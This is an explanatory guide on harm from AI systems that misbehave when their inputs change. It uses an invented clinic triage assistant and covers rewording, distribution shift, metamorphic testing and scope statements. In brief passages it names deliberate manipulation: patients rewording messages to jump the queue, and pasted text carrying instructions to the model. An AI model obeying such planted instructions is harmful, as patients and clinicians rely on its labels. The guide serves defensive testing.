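# Identifying harmful events caused by changes in an AI system's input

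## What a harmful event caused by a change in input is

A harmful event caused by a change in input occurs when an AI system that gave good answers in testing gives a bad one because its input differs from those tested, and someone is hurt or easily could have been. Developers can test only a small part of the inputs a system will receive in use, and some of the rest will differ in ways nobody thought of. Engineers call a system's ability to withstand such differences robustness.

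Some definitions of robustness are broader than others. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it narrowly, as behaviour that stays correct when the input changes slightly but keeps its meaning. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses a broader definition. It combines the statistical sense, resistance to data that differ from the training data, with the software engineering sense, correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. The broader definition suits a search for possible harm, because an error can injure a patient however unusual the input was.

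An input change is any difference between the input developers used to build or test a system and the input it now receives. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Its prompt is everything it receives before it replies, usually instructions from the organisation that runs it followed by the user's message. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it plan and carry out actions, such as sending an email or updating a database, and use the result of each action to choose the next.

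### The clinic assistant

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant, built on a language model, in its patient messaging app. The input is the patient's message, the patient's age and current medicines from the clinic's records, and a fixed set of instructions from the clinic. The assistant gives each message one of three labels. For *Self-care*, the patient receives a page of advice. For *Appointment*, the message goes into a queue, from which a receptionist books a visit. For *Emergency*, the patient receives an instruction to call an ambulance, and an alert appears on the duty nurse's screen.

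The users are the patients, the people who write on their behalf (such as parents of small children), the receptionist and the nurse. The model has two safeguards. A filter forwards any message containing a phrase from a short list, such as "chest pain", to the nurse, whatever label the model gives it. The nurse also reads the day's self-care messages at five o'clock. The assistant only sorts messages. If it also booked visits and changed prescriptions by itself, it would be an agent, and a wrong label could lead to an action before anyone saw the label.

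### Three kinds of input change

A phrasing change alters wording, spelling, layout or data format but not meaning. For example, one patient writes that she has had a fever for three days, and another writes "temp since tues" on a Friday. Both should get the same label. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) states this requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where f is a reliable system, x is an input and T is a rewording that preserves meaning. The language models in that study often gave different answers after natural rewordings that were not designed to cause errors, while their average accuracy stayed fairly steady.

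Those two findings are compatible. Suppose the assistant labels 90 of 100 messages correctly in one wording and 90 of 100 in another, but gets a different ten wrong each time. Accuracy is the same for both wordings, but for 20 patients the label depended on how they wrote their message. Each of these 20 cases is a flip, a change in the system's decision between two inputs that should receive the same decision.

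A content change alters what the input reports or includes. For example, a patient who has bumped her head might add that she takes a blood thinner, which raises the risk of bleeding. The label should then become more urgent, so an assistant that still returns *self-care* has failed. Other additions, such as a complaint about the parking, should not change the label. The amount of altered text is a poor guide to which kind of change has occurred. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that a paraphrase can be far from the original on formal measures of distance between texts even though it keeps the meaning. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" removes only one word but reverses the meaning.

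So steadiness alone doesn't show that a system works well. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images and written instructions, cites conflicting results from one family of tests. In one set, the performance of seven models fell by 22 to 52 points when testers paraphrased the instruction. In another, models with extra training for the task largely ignored the instruction. A robot that ignores its instructions will look steady when they are reworded, just as an assistant that labelled every message *appointment* would never change its label.

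Distribution shift is a change in how often different kinds of input occur, or in what the right answer to them is. Each input can still look normal on its own. Tan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on data from Sweden, which would contain no jumping kangaroos, and then used in Australia. In the clinic example, again with invented figures, the assistant errs on 1% of messages about adults and 10% of messages about infants. When 5% of messages are about infants, the overall error rate is 1.45%. After young families move into a new housing estate nearby, that share rises to 30% and the overall error rate rises to 3.7%, even though the model and its error rate on each kind of message have not changed.

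### Accidents, attacks and chance

An input can differ from the tested ones by accident or because someone changed it on purpose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) calls a failure intentional when an active adversary is trying to subvert the system, for example by adding noise to an X-ray image to change the prediction from normal to abnormal. Its unintentional failures include trouble with tilted, zoomed or noisy images, and systems that their developers never tested in realistic conditions. It also notes that an attacker who only alters a query needs no special access, since the altered query arrives like anyone else's. The clinic may be unable to tell from its records alone whether a patient is in terrible pain or has learned which phrases bring a quicker appointment.

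The distinction between accidental and deliberate changes still matters, mainly for judging how often a harmful event will happen. A team can measure the rate of typing errors. An attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it, so a weakness that accidental changes would expose once in a hundred thousand messages may be exposed every day.

The system also introduces chance, because language models commonly choose their words partly at random. The same message can therefore get different labels on different occasions. If a message gets *emergency* in eight runs out of ten (an invented figure), one different label after a rewording is weak evidence that the wording was responsible. Testers have to run both wordings several times before they can draw conclusions about the system's sensitivity to the input. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* refers in its title to the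 difference between sampling repeated answers to one instruction and sampling answers to several versions of it.

Evaluators ask about both. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), which a Japanese public body wrote for companies that develop or provide AI systems, has three general robustness items for systems built on language models:

- **The same input, repeated.** Is the output consistent when a tester enters the same data several times? For the clinic, this means sending one message ten times and comparing the labels.
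- **Similar inputs.** Is the output consistent across several inputs with similar meaning? The two fever messages are such a pair.
- **Disturbed inputs.** Does the system work stably on mistyped or garbled data, inconsistent notation and adversarial prompts (text that someone has designed to cause a wrong result)?

The last item puts accidents and attacks together, so a team that wants to estimate how often each occurs has to split it. The three items also leave out content changes that ought to alter the answer, and changes in the overall mix of inputs. Some of the guide's additional items for images do cover content. For example, pacifiers usually appear in pictures with infants, so a system may recognise a pacifier less reliably when no infant is there.

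In healthcare, inconsistent output is a fault even when the input's wording has not changed. In slides on its work in that sector, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) explains that outputs that vary under identical conditions are unreliable as a medical record. The current Japanese edition of its general guide, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), keeps the three items but changes the stated risk of unstable output. In 2025 the risk was that users might not come to trust the system. The 2026 edition instead warns that unstable output could affect users' decisions and actions. It adds that agents may be less stable because they interact with other agents and outside tools over many steps. The institute's summary slides include a matching item for agents, on whether output stays consistent across these interactions.

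### From a wrong output to harm

A wrong label causes harm only when somebody acts on it, or fails to act because of it. Tan and colleagues distinguish the ways a system can fail from the effects of those failures when the system is used. For example, a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring program does little damage if teachers use it for feedback on ungraded homework, but the same inaccuracy in a national examination can cause a student to lose a university place.

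Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out the path between the stages, mainly with automated driving in mind. It runs as follows:

1. Limits in the training data or in the model's design leave the model with a weakness, which Burton calls an insufficiency.
2. An input arrives with a triggering condition, the feature of an input or situation that exposes the weakness. (Burton takes the term from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles.)
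3. The model produces a wrong output.
4. The processing that comes after the model, which should detect or correct such errors, does not compensate for this one.
5. The system as a whole takes an unsafe action.

Safety engineers describe harm in terms of losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that someone affected by the system wants to avoid, such as a patient's death or lasting injury. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. In the clinic, one hazard is that a patient has an emergency but is at home with self-care advice, and no clinician knows. Whether a loss follows depends on how fast the illness progresses and whether the patient believes the advice.

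Burton also gives a formal test of whether an output is wrong in a way that matters for safety. For every input i, if the assumptions A(i) hold, the guarantee G(i, M(i)) must hold too, where M(i) is the system's output. The assumptions serve as the application boundary, the stated range of inputs and conditions in which the system must work. Nobody can check every input, so in practice the requirement is that the guarantee holds with at least an agreed probability across inputs that meet the assumptions, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Because of this weighting, distribution shift can make an unchanged system unacceptable. The weights also make the calculation uncertain because, as Burton concedes, no one can characterise them perfectly for a complex setting.

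Design-time measures, such as a better balanced training set, can break the chain by removing causes before the system goes into use. Operation-time measures, such as plausibility checks or comparison with a second sensor, stop the errors that remain. Burton's worked example, a pedestrian detector, suggests that a team cannot count on having both. Burton lists only a check for unfamiliar inputs during operation for false alarms that come from distribution shift, and only a balanced training set for some incorrect classifications.

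Burton adds that a missed pedestrian may be harder to catch after the fact than a false alarm, and more dangerous. The same is probably true in the clinic. A message wrongly labelled *emergency* goes to a nurse, who can see the mistake, whereas a missed emergency sits among dozens of harmless self-care messages. A pedestrian detector works on a sequence of images, so later processing can compensate for a lapse in one of them. But the assistant reads most messages only once, so the clinic depends more heavily on the checks around the assistant.

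This example of a harmful event at the clinic is invented. In testing, staff entered a message that described, in clinical language, chest pain after exertion that spread to the left arm, with sweating. The label was *emergency*. Some weeks later, a 61-year-old man wrote that he had had "a tight band round my ribs" since breakfast, that it went into his left arm, that he was sweaty and that he had probably overdone it in the garden. A clinician would treat the two messages as the same case.

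| Step | What happens | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The man describes his symptoms in everyday words | A follow-up question in the app about pain or pressure in the chest |
| Weakness | The model links the emergency to clinical vocabulary | Training and test messages in patients' own words |
| Output | The label is *self-care*, with advice on muscle strain | A second, independent check of every *self-care* label |
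| Missed safeguard | The filter finds none of its phrases; the nurse will not read the message until five o'clock | A wider list of phrases, or a nurse's review within minutes |
| Harm | The man rests at home through a heart attack and suffers lasting damage to his heart | Advice that tells him plainly when to call an ambulance anyway |

The clinic had a filter to catch this illness if the model missed it, but both depended on clinical vocabulary, so neither detected the illness when it was described in everyday words.

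If the nurse had read the message at 9:15 and phoned, the output would still have been wrong, but there would have been no harmful event because a safeguard worked. If instead the man's daughter had happened to drop in and called an ambulance, he might not have been harmed, but the clinic should still record a harmful event. The response could easily have led to harm, and nothing in the system prevented it.

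## Deciding which inputs, harms and wrong answers are in scope

The man who described a tight band round his ribs got advice on muscle strain partly because nobody at the clinic had written down that the assistant must recognise a heart attack described in everyday words. The first step is to write such requirements into a scope statement. In it, the team lists the channels through which input arrives, the range of inputs the system must handle, the people it could harm and how badly, and the answers that count as wrong. The team also states whether it will consider deliberate attacks. Without a scope statement, testers who find an odd result have no agreed way to decide whether it is a fault.

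A general-purpose model needs a new scope statement for each use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises most audits of algorithms for assessing a system's general properties without considering the conditions it will operate in. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its place in a larger system, starting from descriptions of the component, the system around it and the environment. For a cancer-screening model, the description has to cover how closely an independent clinician checks the output. They also cite models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, whose predictions depend heavily on each hospital's admission criteria. These criteria change with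 demand for beds, so a model could fail in a second hospital even if the data it receives there are normal.

### Input channels

An input channel is any route by which text, data or signals reach the system. The team records who can change the input on each channel, because those people may change it without telling anyone.

| Channel | Who can change what arrives | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | Anyone with access to the app | Patients, and relatives who write for them |
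| Uploaded files | The user, and whoever made the file | None; the app accepts only text |
| Retrieved documents | Their writers and editors | None |
| Results from tools and databases | Whoever enters the data or maintains the software | Age and current medicines, from the clinic's records |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | The user, and the system itself | None; the assistant reads each message alone |
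| Sensors | The surroundings, and whoever installs the device | None |
| Standing instructions | The organisation that runs the system | The clinic manager |

Inputs the assistant doesn't receive deserve as much thought as those it does. It reads each message alone, so if a patient reports a headache at nine and writes "much worse now, been sick twice" at eleven, it labels the second message without taking the headache into account. The app takes no files, but a patient can still paste a hospital letter into a message, which gives the assistant text that someone else wrote. If the clinic later lets patients send photographs, it has to revisit the scope statement.

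### The application boundary

Engineers of self-driving cars call the application boundary the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists environment, geography and time of day as typical restrictions. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) applies the term to aircraft and adds that a good description covers how often each input occurs.

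*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German assessment catalogue, gives the most detailed instructions for writing a boundary. It separates an application's domain, meaning the inputs it should process correctly, from the edge where nobody expects meaningful processing any more. To find the edge, a team lists the disturbances it expects, such as noise or typing errors, and estimates how frequent and how strong each will be and what damage could follow. The team then states the level of disturbance up to which the system must still give correct answers. For a pedestrian detector, that could be the share of the person's body that is hidden. If no number fits, the team should at least set a requirement on the content of the input.

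A numerical limit on changes rarely works well for text, because one missing word can matter more than ten misspelt ones. The clinic therefore requires the assistant to handle any English message that a receptionist could understand on one reading.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three dimensions of variation, which are useful for finding what a draft boundary has left out:

- **Variation within the domain.** Their example is differences between patients of different ethnicity. The clinic would add infants, and people who play down their pain.
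- **Variation from outside factors**, such as the limits of a sensor or the weather. At the clinic, a phone's autocorrect or dictation software can change a message before the patient sends it.
- **Variation that engineers expect from the technology's known ways of failing.** For a language model, these include the sensitivity to natural rewording described above.

The statement also has to specify what happens to inputs outside the boundary. Poretschkin and colleagues want the system to intercept them before the model processes them as normal inputs. In some applications, refusing the input is then enough. But if a patient writes in Polish about crushing chest pain, a notice that the app only reads English leaves her no safer than a wrong *self-care* label would. Her message should go to the nurse at once. When the clinic is closed, the app should show the emergency number and tell her that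 nobody will read the message until morning. Interception can fail, so the event list should still include messages from outside the boundary that reach the model and get a label.

A common error is to limit the scope to the test data. In Burton's formula the guarantee has to hold only where the assumptions hold, so a developer can satisfy it by narrowing the assumptions, without making any patient safer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how far tidy test inputs can be from real ones. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. Given the full text, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who acted out a scenario and could consult one of the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group that used web searches or any other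 method they chose. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message held only part of the necessary information.

The models in that experiment (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but no model can read a symptom that the patient left out. About half of the conversations in that small sample opened with an incomplete message. If the clinic had tested only complete descriptions and set its boundary to match, it would have excluded such messages. Incomplete messages therefore belong inside the boundary, and the correct response to some of them is to involve a person.

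### Who can be harmed, and how badly

Harm to people other than the direct user is also in scope, though it is commonly left out. The user may be a mother and the patient her baby. A false *emergency* can delay an ambulance for someone with no connection to the clinic. It also adds an alert to the nurse's screen, and a nurse who has dismissed thirty false alerts that morning may dismiss a real one. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools rated between 8% and 29% of cases as more urgent than they were. In one of the studies it reviewed, 60% of the users who received such advice intended to follow it.

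For each person on the list, the team writes down the losses and rates the severity of each. The NHS's *Core Information Standard* includes a five-level scale for harm to patients in England. The table shortens the scale's definitions and adds invented examples.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several patients die or suffer permanent, life-changing incapacity | A software update empties every medicines list, and two patients on blood thinners die after head injuries labelled *self-care* |
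| Major | One patient dies or suffers permanent, life-changing incapacity | A missed heart attack leaves a man permanently disabled |
| Considerable | One patient has a severe injury but should recover soon | A girl's appendix bursts while she waits for an appointment |
| Significant | One patient has a minor injury that is slow to heal | An infected cut takes three months to close |
| Minor | One patient has a brief minor injury, upset or inconvenience | A man with indigestion spends an evening in an emergency department |

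The scale counts only patients, so the clinic has to add staff and strangers itself. It also has to decide what counts as "several", since a phrase the model misreads could hurt one patient in March and another in June. The simplest approach is to rate a single occurrence and count repetition only in the frequency estimate, because counting it in both would raise the rank twice. The emptied medicines lists are different because one change affects many patients at once.

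Sources disagree on whether a human check should lower the rating. Poretschkin and colleagues rate an application by the most damage its outputs could cause if no person deliberately reviewed them. Pai considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a no-entry sign, and rates the loss of the warning as minor because the pilot is already looking out for the signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure up to once in a thousand flight hours and sets stricter limits for worse ones, so the rating determines how often the warning may fail. Pai's approach is reasonable where the person acts in time. The nurse's five o'clock review comes too late for a heart attack at breakfast, so the clinic should rate a missed emergency as if there were no review.

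Existing rules won't settle these choices for the clinic. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England is reconsidering the standards for clinical risk in health software, partly because the current versions, from 2018, do not deal adequately with the risks of AI.

### Rules for the expected response

Some errors are far worse than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70. But a team has to recognise an error before it can judge how bad it is, and nobody has written down the right label for every message a patient might send. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Chen's way around it, which is to compare the outputs for several related inputs. A tester may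 know that two messages should get the same answer without knowing what that answer is.

An expected-response rule states how the output should, or should not, change when the input changes in a given way. Testers call it a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

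Here f is the system, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. In one test, GPT-4 judged that a statement did not follow from a text, but judged that it did when the input was paraphrased. One of the answers had to be wrong, and the test could detect this without identifying which.

For the clinic, let the labels run in order of urgency, *self-care* < *appointment* < *emergency*. Three forms of rule cover most of what it needs:

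- **The output must stay the same.** If x₂ is x₁ with changes that make no clinical difference, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). The two fever messages are an example.
- **The output must move in a stated direction.** If x₂ is x₁ plus a danger sign, then f(x₂) ≥ f(x₁). Where clinicians agree that the sign calls for a more urgent label, the rule is stricter: f(x₂) > f(x₁), unless f(x₁) is already *emergency*.
- **The input must be refused or passed to a person.** Let P be the set of inputs that need a person, because they fall outside the boundary or lack a fact that decides the label. If x₁ is not in P, and a change turns it into x₂, which is in P, then f(x₂) ∈ {refuse, pass on}. The clinic allows only *pass on*.

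The clinic needs the strict version of the directional rule because an assistant that labels every message *appointment* satisfies f(x₂) ≥ f(x₁). An assistant that labels every message *emergency* satisfies even the strict version, so the clinic also needs the reverse rule, that the label must become less urgent when a tester removes the only danger sign from a message. The current design can't satisfy the rule on passing messages to a person, because none of the assistant's three labels means "a person should read this". The clinic has to add a way for a message to reach the nurse without a label.

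Ready-made rules need a clinician's review. Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules from 44 papers, and most require the output to stay equivalent when the input changes. Under one rule, deleting sentences from the text should change nothing, but at the clinic the deleted sentence might be "I take a blood thinner". The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. A violation is therefore a reason to look at the pair of messages. How many repeats a fair test needs is a statistical question for the testing stage.

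### When the answer ought to change

The directional rule is meant to catch answers that stay the same when they should change, and recent medical tests suggest that this fault is common.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, asked 28 models whether a drug was safe for a particular patient. Some questions described a fixed case, and others came from sets in which the researchers changed a fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, so that a safety rule started or stopped applying. Mean accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the others, and every model did worse on the changed sets. Because the two groups contained different questions, part of that gap could reflect difficulty. The 89 linked pairs of questions are better evidence. On average, the models answered both questions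 correctly in only 20% of the pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%. The models' explanations often mentioned the changed fact while the final answer stayed the same, so a clinic that reads the explanation to check whether the model has noticed that a patient takes a blood thinner could be misled.

A similar problem arises in conversations. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate urgency at five points during conversations between a nurse and a patient. Deleting the first four turns, which hold the main complaint, changed the models' agreement with the correct ratings. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, even though two of the models could pick out danger signs in them when asked. On 50 of the conversations, models and clinicians chose when to commit to a rating. On a scale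 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, three expert clinicians scored 0.887 or higher and the best model scored 0.295. One possible safeguard for the man with the tight band round his ribs was a follow-up question in the app. These results suggest that the model might keep its first label even after receiving his answer, so the clinic also needs a directional rule for replies.

A change in input can also move an answer in the wrong direction. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses, the tool's crisis messages for people with suicidal thoughts appeared more often when the person described no specific method than when they described one. This breaks the directional rule, because a specific method is normally a sign of greater danger. In borderline cases, the odds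 that a recommendation would shift were nearly twelve times higher when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Whether such a shift is a fault depends on the rule. A relative's observation that the patient is eating normally is evidence, while "he always makes a fuss" probably isn't, and the clinic should write down that such opinions must not lower a label.

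### Whether to include attackers

Including attackers adds a great deal of work, and leaving them out can be legitimate. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) excludes them for one component of a driverless regional train, a model that finds the track in camera images. It does so because the train's risk analysis rated it extremely unlikely that anyone would craft images to hijack the system, and because researchers still dispute whether testing and hardening a model against such images does much good. The paper's method requires a written argument for any such exclusion, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use.

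The argument that crafted inputs are unlikely is the stronger one, but it depends on the setting. It fails when people gain from a wrong output and can easily try many inputs, or when outsiders can write text that the system will read. Poretschkin and colleagues say crafted inputs matter most at publicly accessible interfaces. Doubts about hardening do not make the harm any less likely. If no defence works well, the team may have to restrict what the system does. Crafted inputs are also useful for testing where no attacker exists, because they generally reveal weaknesses that matter outside attacks too, as the Fraunhofer catalogue explains.

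The train argument fails at the clinic. Any patient can reword a message until it brings a quicker appointment, and another patient then loses the slot. The clinic's scope therefore includes both patients who overstate their symptoms and pasted text that contains instructions to the model. It excludes intruders who break into the records system, because the clinic's IT security staff already deal with them. The clinic records that reason with the names of the people who approved it. The scope statement fits in a short table.

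| Part | The clinic's decision |
|---|---|
| Input channels | Text messages, age and medicines from the records, the clinic's instructions |
| Application boundary | English messages about registered patients that a receptionist could understand on one reading, including misspelt and incomplete ones |
| Outside the boundary | To the nurse without a label; when the clinic is closed, the app shows the emergency number |
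| People affected | Patients, relatives who write for them, other patients in the queue, staff, people elsewhere who need an ambulance |
| Severity | Five NHS levels, extended to people who are not patients; no credit for the five o'clock review |
| Wrong answers | A label that changes with wording alone; one that stays put or moves the wrong way when a deciding fact changes; any label on a message that needs a person |
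| Attackers | Included: overstated symptoms, instructions in pasted text. Excluded: intruders in the records system |

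## Listing changes in phrasing and format

The clinic's first rule is that wording alone must not change a label. To apply it, testers need a list of wording changes to try. They can draft one by asking how two patients with the same illness might write different messages, and how the same medical record might reach the assistant in different forms.

| Change | Two versions that need the same label | Usual cause |
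|---|---|---|
| Spelling and typing slips | "pain in my chest" / "pian in mychest" | Phone keyboards, autocorrect, dictation |
| Word choice | "short of breath" / "can't get my breath" | Clinical or everyday vocabulary |
| Sentence structure | "I have had a fever for three days" / "fever, 3 days" | Haste or habit |
| Order | The rash first and the stiff neck last / the reverse | Patients start with what bothers them most |
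| Padding | A plain message / the same message between quotation marks or blank lines | Copying and pasting |
| Layout | One paragraph / a list with dashes | Different phones and habits |
| Language or dialect | "I've been sick twice" / "I've thrown up twice" | Regional English, English as a second language |
| Format of tool data | "warfarin 5 mg" / "WARFARIN TAB 5MG" | An update to the records software |
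| Standing instructions | "Choose one label" / "Reply with a single label" | Edits by the clinic manager |

Both versions in a pair must mean the same thing, and software that rewrites text can get this wrong. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) automatically swapped medical terms for synonyms. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" is harmless, but another example replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body, with "stethoscope". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a rewording that makes the question easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the country and its capital.

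*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test for rewordings, accepting one only if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains everything needed to reach it. A model checked samples of every type of change, human experts also checked the riskiest types, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. At the clinic, a clinician should make this judgment. Testers should take particular care when deleting small common words such as "the", because standard lists of these words often include "no" and "not".

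A format change can also remove information from a record. If a software update turns "8 months" into "8", the assistant may treat a baby as an eight-year-old. This changes the content, even if the software company calls it formatting.

### Why the same meaning can get a different answer

Before a language model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. "Chest" is probably a single token, while "chset" may become two or three. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. The list at the last position, called the hidden state, determines the probability of each possible next token. Two messages that mean the same thing but are written differently therefore start as different numbers, and the calculation isn't guaranteed to give them the same probabilities.

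Whether a rewording changes the label depends on how close the model's decision was. Suppose the model gives *appointment* a probability of 46% and *self-care* 44%. A rewording that moves two points from the first to the second changes the label. If the probabilities were 97% and 2%, the same shift would not change it. The model can be nearly undecided about a message that any clinician would find obvious, as may have happened with the message about a tight band.

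Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the size of the shift mathematically. Let h₀ be the hidden state at some layer for the original prompt and h₁ the hidden state for the reworded one, so that Δh = h₁ − h₀ is the distance and direction between them. Let π(y | h) be the probability of a particular next token y, for example the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curved function as a straight line close to a known point, then gives:

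Δ log π(y | h) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The gradient, ∇ log π(y | h₀), measures how steeply the log probability rises or falls as the hidden state changes. As long as the approximation holds, the shift can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of Δh:

|Δ log π(y | h)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

A rewording can change the answer a lot only if it moves the hidden state far, or if the probability is very sensitive to small movements. If either the movement or the sensitivity were close to zero, the wording would hardly matter.

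Liu and Chu found that the upper limit doesn't shrink towards zero. In one small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient became smaller, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. By contrast, an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. When they forced the two prompts' hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which is good evidence that the distance causes some of the sensitivity.

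Typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by slips in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced a few words. Liu and Chu think this is because a typing error breaks up a word's tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Reordering tokens in the instructions also had more effect than replacing one with a synonym.

The account has several limits. The largest model had four billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have. The formula covers one next token, whereas many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The straight-line approximation also becomes less accurate as the distance grows, and growing distance is the paper's main finding. The language model's distances aren't directly comparable with the image classifier's. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists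 of numbers to length one, so no distance there could exceed 2. A distance of 70 means that they didn't scale the language model's lists, so part of the growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers. The formula also gives only an upper limit on how far an answer could move, and most answers will move less. It helps to explain why typing errors do more damage than paraphrases, but a clinic couldn't use it to predict which patient's label will change.

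### How much each change matters

Romanou and colleagues measured how much phrasing changes reduced larger models' accuracy on six multiple-choice test sets. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models, which anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change in each group.

| Group of changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
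|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors; split, merged or missing words; extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Padding before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

(Added text is a content change in the terms used here, although it should not affect the answer.)

Each figure comes from the worst change in its group, so it overstates the effect of an ordinary mistake. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by about two points. But real messages often contain several mistakes at once. Accuracy in two of the open models fell fairly steadily as the number of typing errors rose, and some pairs of different changes cut a small Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45%.

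Current systems may do better, since newer models have replaced both commercial ones and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. But more reasoning is unlikely to remove the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, it made fewer errors overall, but the loss from three of the most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The low figures for paraphrases call for some caution because another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues note that a model's paraphrase may be easier for other models because it makes the language more standard. Patients' own wording is often less standard. For example, a man might describe crushing chest pain as "a tight band round my ribs", and experiments with tidy rewrites don't show how models respond to such wording.

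The same study separates two reasons why a model answers some questions correctly and others wrongly. Some questions are hard for the model in every wording, while others depend on the wording. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions, based on each question's average score over all its wordings. V_prompt is the average variance within a question when only the wording changes. V_prompt made up about half of the total for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance.

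The share of variance due to wording can rise even when the assistant improves. Suppose the clinic sends 100 messages in ten wordings each. The assistant labels 80 correctly in every wording, 10 wrongly in every wording, and 10 correctly in half of the wordings. Wording then accounts for 20% of the variance in correctness. If the developer fixes the 10 messages that were always wrong, the share rises to 53%, although the same 10 messages still get different labels in different wordings. The clinic should therefore count the messages whose labels change with wording, since the share is more useful for comparing test sets.

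*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) measured how often paraphrasing a question changes a model's answer. A model wrote five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and 34 models answered all six versions. On average, models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions in each test set. Most models were also less accurate on the paraphrases than on the original wording, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. The models' ranking hardly changed, so a buyer who only looks at which model comes first would miss the problem.

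Most of these were open models from 2023 and 2024, and the test took the single most probable token as the answer, so the models could not reason before answering. Memorization may also explain some of the lost accuracy, since the original questions had been public for years and the researchers suspect that models learned some of them word for word. The clinic's own test messages should avoid this problem if nobody has published them. Memorization explains the changes of answer less well, because many of them must have occurred between paraphrases that were all new.

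Agents give a broader comparison, because rewording is only one of the things that can go wrong for them. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. In GAIA, an agent answers 165 questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, it handles customers' requests to an airline, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that earlier work had cleared of errors. For each task they generated five rewordings that imitated hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their measure is a ratio:

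R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

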